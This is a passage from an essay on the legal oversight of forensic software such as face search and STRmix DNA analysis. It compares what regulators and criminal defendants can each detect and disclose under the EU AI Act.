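A regulator would also want to know whether a system performs acceptably overall, while a defendant needs to know whether it was right about him. Suppose a regulator approves a face search that returns a false candidate in 1% of searches for people who are not in the gallery. At Britain's rate of 25,000 searches a month, if half are for absent people, about 125 searches a month would produce a false candidate. The regulator may have been right to approve the system, but that does not help an innocent person returned by one of those searches. He needs the picture police searched with, his score, the threshold and the names of the other candidates, and a regulator's file on the product contains none of these.

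Defendants are badly placed to find other kinds of error, such as a bias that appears only across thousands of searches. A regulator can test the software on every group, compare its versions, and order a correction that protects people who will never hear of the problem. It can also act when everyone in a case has a reason to stop asking questions, as when a defendant accepts a plea offer. But it could not cross-examine the analyst who edited the probe or chose the number of contributors.

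Regulators and defence teams could use each other's findings. Many courts require a specific reason before they order disclosure, and a defence lawyer could cite a regulator's findings as that reason if they were published for each software version. The EU AI Act protects trade secrets, but an error rate measured by the regulator need not reveal how the software works. An expert who found a fault under a protective order could also report it to the regulator, if the order allowed it.

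When a developer admits a fault, the AI Act requires it to correct the system and inform the police forces or laboratories that use it. The Act does not require anyone to tell people convicted with the help of the faulty version. South Australia's laboratory did reissue its statements after STRmix's developers corrected a coding fault.
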